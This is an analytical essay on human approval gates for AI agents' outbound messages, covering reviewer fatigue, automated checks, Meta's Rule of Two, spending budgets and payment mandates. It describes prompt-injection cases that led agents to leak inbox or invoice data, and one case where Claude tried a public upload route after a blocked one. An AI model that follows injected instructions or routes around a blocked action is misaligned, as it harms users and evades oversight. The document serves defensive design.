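An operator could avoid most of these disputes over labels by having a person approve every message before it is sent. In its strict form, this rule covers anything an agent writes that an outsider will receive, including emails, chat replies, public posts, comments, calendar invitations and text entered in another organisation's web form. A change in an order system that automatically emails the customer should count too. A note to a colleague doesn't count if it stays inside the organisation. Web searches and page visits can disclose private information, but they don't count because they aren't messages.

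"By default" means the agent must ask for approval before sending a message unless the operator has decided otherwise. An operator may later exempt order confirmations, for example, but the agent never sends a message without approval just because nobody thought about the setting.

The approver is a person who acts for the principal and knows enough to recognise a mistake. For a personal assistant, that is the user. For the pump supplier, it is a salesperson who knows the prices, and probably not the engineer who maintains the agent.

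The approver sees the final text, all recipients and any attachments, and the approval applies only to that version. If the agent changes the price after the salesperson has approved the message, it has to ask again. This guards against a known problem: *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that an agent may carry out a different action from the one its user approved.

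### What products ask before sending

Work, an agent product from Mistral, comes closest to requiring a person's approval for every outbound message by default. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, it asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. Glean, which sells agents to companies, also pauses before sending an email, but only in its web application. Glean did not change how its agents work in Slack and Microsoft Teams, so a company may have different rules for similar messages.

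OpenAI lets users choose when ChatGPT must ask before acting through an app. The settings described in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* range from asking before every action, even reading, to allowing everything. The document lists sending an email, message, comment or invitation among the actions that may need additional review. For the shared agents that companies build in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) states that any action that writes to another system needs a person's approval by default, though whoever builds the agent can change this.

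ChatGPT can also operate a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it should ask the user before taking an action that is hard to reverse or creates a real-world commitment, such as a booking or a payment. One suggested task is requesting quotes from businesses, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT would ask before sending such a request.

Anthropic is moving away from asking users to approve each action. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most subscribers, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. In this mode, an automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that always need the user's explicit permission, such as granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information into websites. Sending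 a message isn't on the list, but the guide advises users to stay close, or switch back to manual approval, when Claude sends messages in their name.

### Why have a person read each message?

The main argument for the rule is timing. Discarding a draft restores everything, and no repair after delivery is as reliable.

Also, skipping approval saves the operator half a minute, but much of the harm falls on outsiders such as Scott Shambaugh, who never agreed to the risk. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), recommends an independent check before an agent contacts customers or sends funds.

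Requiring approval can also catch both mistakes and manipulation. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. In an example from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a spam email tells an assistant to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. A user who reviews the outgoing email can stop it by noticing that it shouldn't go to that address, without knowing whether the assistant misunderstood a request or followed an attacker's instructions.

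A critic might prefer to let a capable agent decide when to ask, but the evidence on whether agents do this well is mixed. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, and separately showed the same model the same screen and asked whether to stop or proceed. Across five configurations, the agents confirmed 16% to 68% of the harmful items for which the model had answered "stop". But in the study by Zhao and colleagues, the newest models never acted when they could see that a second record matched the request. Agents may be getting better at asking, but an operator who needs a guaranteed pause has to build it outside the model.

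### Volume, delay and blame

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median reviewer took 16 seconds to decide on a request with an ordinary prompt, and 33 seconds with the clearest presentation of the evidence. At those speeds, reviewing 500 messages a week would take between 2.3 and 4.6 hours, which a pump supplier could probably manage. A retailer whose agent sends 5,000 messages a day would need about 46 hours of review every day at the slower speed, or six full-time employees.

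Approval may also have to wait until a salesperson is back from lunch. By then a customer may have left the chat, and a correction may come too late to help, even if the operator puts corrections at the front of the queue.

Users also get around rules that interrupt them too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which control the computer directly. OpenAI warns companies that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight.

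A supporter of the rule can answer that these users face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all about commands and files. A coding agent rarely emails anyone, so if it asked only before publishing or sending something, its user would see far fewer prompts and might read them.

The rule may also shift blame within the organisation. If the agent quotes €408 and a salesperson approves it, the customer's claim is still against the supplier, but the salesperson's name is in the log. That seems unfair if the salesperson had 300 messages to approve that day and no price list on the screen. A supporter of the rule might reply that people read more carefully when their name is on the decision, but that argument is reasonable only if the approver has the time, information and authority to refuse.

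### Do approvers catch the bad requests?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither figure proves that people click without reading, because a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% were bad. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

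In a more informative, controlled test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

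Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. On this evidence, adding a tired approver to a good automated check helps very little.

The test has important limits. Anthropic published it to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. They also judged commands, which can be harder to read than emails. A salesperson may well notice an odd price more easily than a programmer notices a dangerous command.

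The rejection rate in real use may also fall as reviewers gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Among reviewers who had dealt with two or more agents, approval rates rose over time by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the agent. The rise was similar across three agents, which suggests that the reviewers had changed, but the agents may also have improved. The study had too little data to separate the two explanations.

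*Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, shows how such a habit can form. The user describes approving the same kind of update to a project list every time and asks for a way to stop the prompts. The habit is reasonable when every request is harmless, but it gives the user no practice in spotting a rare harmful one.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a model in which every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. A system that refers 500 actions a day to a person may then be less safe than one that refers five. The model shows how fatigue could cancel the benefit of more checks, but not how many checks it would take with real people.

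#### When the message looks harmless

Some messages are harmful for reasons the approver can't see in the text. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

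Researchers tested four ways of presenting approval requests. Each of 80 volunteers used one of the four to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
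| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. In the best version, the screen showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. This version seemed to help more than the log alone, but the difference could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

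These reviewers did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because reviewing was their only job and they expected unsafe requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, whereas a salesperson may read hundreds of good messages before a bad one. The results are therefore better evidence for how to design an approval screen than for how many mistakes its users will catch.

The €408 quote is even harder to catch, because even the complete history would show the agent doing what it should. Only someone who remembers that the pump costs €480 would stop the email.

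### What a replay of 2,158 recorded runs shows

Waghmare and Sufi compared rules for deciding when an agent must ask for approval. They worked out where each rule would have paused the agent in 2,158 recorded runs from two public tests of agents. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in what the agent read. The other 1,209 were harmless.

A simple read/write rule pauses the agent before any action that changes something. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard uses their scheme's session tracking to also pause outgoing actions once the agent has read data.

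| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard covered 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, with only nine more pauses. It covered all 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a way for data to leave. A rule that covers only messages would probably have missed them too, because a page visit isn't a message. Having a person read every email is therefore a poor defence for an agent that can also browse freely.

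The session guard was about as annoying to use as the read/write rule. Of the 770 harmless runs in which agents completed their task, 119 would have finished without a pause under the session guard, compared with 118 under the read/write rule.

The perfect score also covers only 29 of the 47 runs in which the attack succeeded, because Waghmare and Sufi left out the other 18, where they couldn't link the attack to a particular action. All the recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody approved or refused anything. The replay kept counting after each pause, although a real refusal might have changed everything the agent did next.

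A pause is useful only if the person refuses. If approvers refused attack actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, 13.6%, they would stop about four of the 29. At the best rate in Hossain and colleagues' study, they would stop 22. Both estimates use rates measured on other tasks, but they suggest that the approver's attention could matter more than the choice between these two rules.

### Narrower rules

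Operators can also keep people for some messages and let others go.

#### Approved recipients and approved text

An operator can let an agent write freely to a list of approved recipients and require approval for anyone else. This prevents unsolicited emails to strangers, and an attacker can't add their own address to the list. But it doesn't restrict what the agent writes to approved recipients. The auditor was one, and the customer who received the €408 quote would probably be one too.

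Approval can also expire. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes website permissions that can last for one response or one conversation. A supplier could let its agent write to a customer about a single enquiry, so the agent would have to ask again before writing to them next month.

Templates restrict the text instead. If the agent can send only "Your order [number] will arrive on [date]", it can't reveal the supplier's lowest price or promise a phone call, though it can still enter the wrong date. Companies that use OpenAI's workspace agents can limit the values an action accepts, and a similar limit could keep a price field above €450. Templates suit reminders and delivery notices, but they help little in a negotiation, where nobody knows in advance what the agent will need to write.

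#### Sampling and hold windows

With sampling, a person reads a random share of the messages. A 10% sample before sending stops at most 10% of the mistakes, so sampling is mainly a way to learn how often the agent goes wrong. Suppose one message in 150 contains a leak and a reviewer reads 50 messages a week. The chance of finding at least one leak within four weeks is

1 − (149/150)²⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

if the reviewer recognises every leak they read. The operator also needs a record to sample from. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of how developers work with coding agents, only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

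A hold window sends a message after a delay unless someone cancels it, while an approval gate holds the message until someone approves it. The hold window needs no clicks, but it also sends messages that nobody has checked. It is reasonable for a quote to a regular customer if software checks the price during the delay, but a poor choice for an email that an agent writes to a stranger at three in the morning, when nobody is likely to be there to stop it.

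#### Automated review

A second program can check every message without the fatigue that affects a human reviewer. Anthropic instructs its automated check never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. In one internal case, after Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this and asked the user what to do.

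Automated checks miss things too. In an earlier test, Anthropic's check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. An instruction to "send the customer our best offer" could cause the same problem, because it seems to authorise any price. Anthropic's tests used coding sessions, so they don't show how well the check works on quotes and promises.

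The program and the person can also divide the work. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new one. It blocked actions that broke the user's instructions or that it couldn't assess. Without human help, it reduced the number of unsafe actions that two small models carried out from 110 to 13 in 240 runs. The models also completed eight fewer of 240 harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the cases the monitor can't assess to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. They haven't tested this step, which would save human attention for decisions that software can't make.

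#### Meta's Rule of Two

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The properties are reading untrustworthy content, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with outsiders.

An email assistant normally has all three, and so does the pump supplier's agent if it reads customers' emails, knows the lowest acceptable price and sends replies. The supplier can remove or restrict any one of them:

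| What the supplier limits | How the agent then works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy content | It reads emails only from trusted senders | Enquiries from new customers |
| Private data | It sees only the public price list | The ability to negotiate |
| Outside communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Speed, or replies to new customers |

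The rule requires human approval only where an attacker could use private data against its owner. An agent that answers public questions from a public price list can reply to anyone without supervision, because even a manipulated reply can't reveal anything private.

Meta designed the rule to limit the damage from prompt injection, and warns that it is not enough to prevent spam or an agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads only the supplier's internal price list and emails regular customers every Monday has just two of the properties, so the rule would let it send the €408 quote without approval. Meta also acknowledges that a design following the rule can fail if the user blindly confirms a warning, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

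### Where the universal default works

Requiring approval for every message works well for a personal assistant that writes a few emails a day. The user knows the recipients and the purpose, and a glance at the address line would have shown the three lawyers on a single thread. Reading ten emails takes a few minutes, so the user has little reason to turn the approval prompts off.

Approval by default also suits agents that write to people who never asked to hear from them. One person could have reviewed the AI Village agents' 300 or so emails in under three hours, at 33 seconds each. An approver who checked the claims would probably have noticed the invented testimonials. They might still have let the thank-you note to Rob Pike through, but they could have stopped the next one after he complained. If an operator has no time to read such messages, the agent can send fewer of them without any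 loss to the recipients.

The same reasoning supports having a person approve offers, contracts and public statements about named people. These are rare compared with routine replies, and the harm from a mistake in one can far outweigh the time spent approving it.

Approval by default doesn't suit live customer service, where customers have asked a question and would have to wait longer for the answer. At thousands of messages a day, reviewers would probably approve out of habit and catch few mistakes. Appointment reminders and delivery notices don't need individual approval either, because templates can control nearly everything they disclose. For both, it makes more sense to check every message automatically and ask a person only about discounts, unusual promises and other exceptions.

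An operator can also start with universal approval and relax it later. Suppose a salesperson approves 1,000 of the agent's quotes and never finds a mistake. If the salesperson would have caught every mistake, and the quotes are independent, the true error rate is probably below 0.3%, because a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one mistake. But if the salesperson catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the same clean record is compatible with an error rate of about 2.2%. The operator can estimate how many mistakes the salesperson catches by planting known errors in the queue, as Reid and colleagues recommend.

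## How should tiers treat disclosure and reliance?

An operator who starts with universal approval and wants to relax it has to decide which messages the agent may send alone. There are broadly three ways to do this:

- **Categorical.** Every disclosure to an outsider and every commitment goes in the top tier, so a person approves each one.
- **Graded.** The tier depends on who receives the message, what it contains, how long the principal can still withdraw it, how likely the recipient is to rely on it, and which programs will react to it.
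- **Budget.** The agent acts alone inside limits that a person fixed beforehand, such as a lowest price and a weekly total.

### The categorical design

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme comes close to this design because it lets an operator lower the class of most actions but never that of a disclosure. The design's main advantage is that nobody has to predict what a recipient will do. An auditor can also check it easily by matching each sent message to an approval.

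Human approval becomes less reliable when there are too many requests. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads the identity programme in the cybersecurity division of the US standards agency NIST, has warned that policies for agents must avoid "consent exhaustion", according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. An exhausted approver may be worse than none, because the log will record a human check even if the person barely looked at the request.

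A retailer can't have its agent write to fewer people, as a defender might suggest. It would have to let one approval cover thousands of similar messages, which is the same as the budget design.

### The graded design

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes software that can become stricter after the agent has read confidential content, as Waghmare and Sufi's session guard can. Besides allowing or refusing an email, the software could remove a recipient, add a sentence saying that the price needs confirmation, or hold the message until a condition is met.

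A simple inequality shows what a grade should reflect. Asking a person is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c + d

where p is the chance that the message contains a mistake nobody can correct in time, q is the chance that the approver catches it, L is the loss it would cause, c is the cost of the approver's time, and d is the expected cost of the delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 1%, q is 50% and the delay is harmless. An approver who takes 33 seconds and costs €30 an hour adds about €0.28 per message, so asking pays when L is above €55. A delivery date that could cost someone €20 can go out alone, but a quote that could cost €720 can't.

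The supplier usually can't see L. A customer who would lose nothing from a late delivery looks the same in the order system as one who has booked a €300 fitter. The supplier may also count only its own losses, even though the customer would pay the fitter.

The best approach is to grade messages on facts that ordinary software can observe, such as whether the recipient is new, whether the text contains a price or names a person, and whether the agent has read confidential data. If the software can't determine one of these facts, the message goes in the top tier. This loses some precision, and two operators could still grade the same email differently, but neither has to guess what a customer is planning.

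### The budget design

Companies already use budgets for purchases. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that a product Mastercard introduced in June 2026 lets a business define what its agent may buy and how much it may spend, with the limits applied at the point of payment. Waghmare and Sufi also allow a pre-approved budget for actions that the principal can compensate for. But their replay of recorded runs used no such budget, so it doesn't show how many approvals a budget would avoid.

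A seller can set a budget too. Suppose the pump supplier lets its agent discount the €480 list price by up to 15%, with a limit of €1,000 in total discounts per week. A mistaken quote of €408 per pump is exactly 15% off, so it passes. If the quote is for ten pumps, it uses €720 of the week's allowance, and a second quote like it would need a person's approval. The supplier knows in advance how much revenue it can lose to discounts in a week, however badly the agent performs.

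For the limit to work, the software should count an offer when the agent makes it, not when the customer pays. Otherwise the agent could have fifty offers open at once. Dakota does the same with agents' payments, counting a scheduled payment before it is made against the budget for the period in which it is due. The budget also needs an overall ceiling, because a limit of €200 in discounts per customer allows €20,000 across a hundred customers. Dakota requires a ceiling for any business that adds a payee, because each new payee would otherwise bring a new budget.

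Many harmful messages don't count against such a budget. An agent that reveals the supplier's lowest acceptable price, or accuses a competitor of fraud, hasn't given any discount. A budget therefore can't be the only rule. It is reasonable to use budgets only for things that software can count and to send everything else to a person. Even for quotes, a budget can understate what the supplier may owe. If the supplier refuses to honour the €408 price after the customer has paid a fitter, it may owe €1,020, although only €720 had counted against the budget.

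### Five actions under the three designs

The table applies each design to five actions by the pump supplier's agent. The budget here allows discounts of up to 10%, delivery dates that match the carrier's records, and orders of up to 50 pumps a week. In the last row, the agent marks a pump as "low stock" in a system that the manufacturer's reorder program reads, and the program ships 40 more.

| Action | Categorical | Graded | Budget |
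|---|---|---|---|
| A note telling a colleague how many pumps are left | Act alone | Act alone | Act alone |
| A delivery date sent to the customer who placed the order | Ask | Act alone, then notify a salesperson | Act alone if the date matches the carrier's |
| A binding offer of ten pumps at €408 | Ask | Ask | Ask, because the discount exceeds 10% |
| A public post about a new pump | Ask | Ask | Ask, because no limit covers it |
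| A status change that starts the reorder program | Ask, if the operator knows about the program | Ask, if the operator knows about the program | Act alone up to 50 pumps, if the software counts the change as an order |

**The delivery date** is probably the most common of the five, and the categorical design handles it worst. The approver would check the same carrier record the agent used, so approval adds a delay and little information. The other two designs free the approver for messages where they have information the software lacks.

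All the designs seem to treat the offer the same way, but they differ if the price is slightly higher. A mistaken quote of €432 is within the 10% limit, so the agent sends it and the supplier may lose €480 on ten pumps. The graded design would still have a person check it. A business that sends two quotes a week should probably have a person check each one. One that sends 200 a day may do better to accept a known maximum loss, especially since a price limit, unlike a tired reviewer, would stop every quote of €408.

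The status change is the hardest to classify because it looks like an edit to a record. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that their tests don't show whether their scheme can reliably classify hidden automation downstream. The graded design explicitly considers such programs, but somebody still has to discover them. A budget on the receiving side works better here. If the manufacturer ships no more than 50 pumps a week on an automatic signal, the limit holds even if the supplier doesn't know about the reorder program.

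The internal note is harmless only because of its content. The recruiting agent described earlier emailed a background-check note to an engineering manager at the same company. A categorical rule about outsiders would have allowed that email, while a graded rule that considers both recipient and content could have stopped it.

No single design therefore suits all five actions. A sensible combination would require human approval for public statements and the disclosure of secrets, put a budget on prices and orders, and grade the routine correspondence in between.

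### Wording that makes a mistake cheaper

An operator can also reduce the harm of a wrong message by changing how the agent writes it. Suppose the supplier's agent sends this instead of a plain quote:

> Our automated assistant has calculated a provisional price of €408 per pump. It becomes an offer only if Ana Ruiz in sales confirms it in writing. She will reply by 15:00 on Tuesday. Please don't turn down other quotes before then.

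If the email goes out on Monday, Ruiz will find the error on Tuesday. The customer can then still accept the rival's €430 offer before it expires on Wednesday, and so loses a day instead of €500.

The quote is easier to withdraw mainly because it says the price needs confirmation, so it isn't yet an offer. But that condition also creates a new promise, that Ruiz will reply by Tuesday, so the operator has to make sure she knows about it. The condition has no effect on purchasing software that reads only the price. For that software, the quote needs a separate field marked "provisional", or no price at all until someone has checked it.

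An expiry date limits how long the supplier is exposed, because a customer can't accept an offer after it lapses. It gives the supplier little protection if the customer accepts quickly, and a fixed date may commit the supplier to keeping the offer open until then. Wording such as "This offer ends on Tuesday at 17:00, and we may withdraw it earlier" is safer, although its effect can depend on the applicable law. A very short deadline may also rush the customer into a decision.

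The named contact lets a customer who doubts the price check it with someone who can correct it. But a name can also increase reliance, because the customer may assume Ruiz has already approved the price. The example therefore states what she has yet to do.

None of this helps with a disclosure. The customer still learns that the supplier once calculated €408, and a request to keep a secret confidential arrives together with the secret. If every email carried the same warning, customers would probably start to ignore it, so the agent should use it only for unconfirmed figures.

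### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, turns the budget design into a technical standard for purchases. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while its user is away. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the donation to 28 April 2026 and reports that a working group at FIDO, an industry association that writes open standards, will develop the protocol further. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2 in late August.

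A mandate is a digitally signed record of what an agent may do. Each purchase needs two. The seller receives a checkout mandate that covers the goods, and the firms that handle the payment receive a payment mandate that covers the money. In the documentation's example, a user who will be away wants a particular pair of shoes:

1. The agent drafts the limits, which are one pair of that model, from one named shop, for at most $200.
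2. The user reads and signs them on a screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved. The mandates are "open" at this stage because there is no specific purchase yet.
3. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop signs a checkout listing the item and the price.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for exactly that checkout and presents them with the open ones.
5. The shop and the payment firms compare the purchase with the limits and reject it if anything doesn't match.

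AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also requires the checks in the last step to run in ordinary code, so an agent can't get past them by persuasion. It recommends giving mandates the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. In the example, they expire after an hour.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the payment limits a user can set: the amount of one payment, the total over several, the permitted sellers, the dates, and how often the agent may pay (for example, monthly and at most 12 times). The checkout mandate can fix the items and quantities. A limit of two boxes would have stopped the agent in the earlier example from ordering 101 two-packs of dog food, provided the user read the limit before signing it.

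Limits on total spending are harder to enforce than limits on single payments because somebody has to track earlier payments. EMVCo, the body that manages technical specifications for card payments, noted in a 2026 draft framework that cumulative budgets and recurring purchases may require a record that several participants share.

#### What the mandate leaves open

The protocol doesn't limit what the agent says. Its specification leaves it to other standards to cover how the agent communicates with the shop and how it works out what its user wants. An agent with a valid $200 mandate can tell the shop that its user would pay $200, mention that the shoes are for someone in hospital, or promise ten more orders next month. These messages don't move any money, so they don't trigger a check.

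Merchants have a similar problem. Lee Campbell, who leads identity and authentication for Android at Google, has said that they struggle to ensure that an agent accurately represents their offer and its conditions (Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*). If a shopping agent wrongly tells its user that returns are free, the user may sign a valid mandate for shoes they can't send back.

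Mandates also protect the buyer's money more than the seller's. Suppose a customer's agent may pay up to €450 per pump, and the supplier's system signs a checkout at the mistaken price of €408. Every check passes because the price is below the customer's limit. The sale may be complete within seconds, and the supplier's signature is then evidence of the price. AP2 lets a seller return an error that brings the customer back to confirm the purchase. This would gain some time, but the seller's software first has to detect a possible problem.

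### When waiting causes the harm

At 02:00 on a Saturday, the supplier's agent reads three customer reports that the seals on one pump model have failed and let water into the wiring. Nobody who can approve a message will be awake before 08:00.

All three designs hold the warning back because it is a disclosure to outsiders, the recipients will rely on it heavily, and no budget covers it. Yet someone could be injured if the agent stays silent for six hours. Tiers classify tool calls, and staying silent isn't one, so no tier applies to it. The harm from delay is the term d in the inequality above, which is close to zero for most quotes but may outweigh everything else for a safety warning.

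Sometimes the agent can take a smaller step that keeps the choice open. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a flight overnight, holds the fare, and asks its user to approve the booking in the morning. Similarly, the supplier's agent could stop shipping the pump, since the supplier can easily resume shipments later. This would protect future customers but not those who already have the pump.

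The operator needs to decide in advance what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. A request to approve a discount can lapse. A request to approve a warning should go to a second person after, say, ten minutes. If that person doesn't answer either, the agent could send a text that an engineer wrote beforehand, filling in only the model number.

Letting the agent send the warning without approval has risks too. If a pump keeps a cellar dry, a customer who switches it off may come back to a flood, so the engineer has to consider how the advice would affect different buildings. Someone could also send three false reports to make the supplier's customers shut down their pumps. The rule should therefore require evidence that an outsider can't easily fake, such as a failure in the supplier's own tests, before the agent may send the warning without approval. If the agent has only three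 unverified emails at night, it should wake somebody up rather than write to every customer.

### When someone begins to rely on an earlier message

On Monday, the agent tells a customer that the pumps will arrive on Friday. It sends the message on its own, because a wrong date is easy to correct. On Tuesday, the customer replies that a fitter is coming on Friday and the fitter's €300 fee isn't refundable. On Wednesday, the carrier moves the delivery to the following week.

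Anything the agent does next about that date should go in a higher tier, because a new date would have cost the customer nothing on Monday evening but costs €300 by Wednesday. Moving Monday's message to a higher tier now achieves nothing, since the agent has already sent it. Withdrawing a statement can ruin plans that somebody has based on it, just as restoring an old file can erase a colleague's later work.

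The operator could keep a list of the agent's open statements, with the recipient and any sign of reliance, such as a reply, a payment or a booking. When a sign appears, software raises the tier for changing that statement. But most customers don't report their plans, so the list will miss many cases of reliance. The agent can catch more of them by adding a request to its first message, such as "Please tell us before you book anyone for Friday."

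A higher tier must not delay the bad news, though. If the agent has to wait for approval before it tells the customer about the new date, the fitter may arrive on Friday and find no pumps. It is better for the agent to tell the customer immediately that the delivery has moved, and for a person to decide whether the supplier will pay for the fitter, because offering to pay would be a new commitment.

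Reliance can also begin without any message to the supplier. Suppose the agent updates a public stock page that only people read, and then a customer connects its purchasing software to the page. From then on, every edit can start an order, even though the agent and the page work as before. The supplier might notice the new visitor, but only if somebody checks the web server's logs. An operator should therefore review the page's tier regularly, and whenever an unfamiliar program starts reading it.
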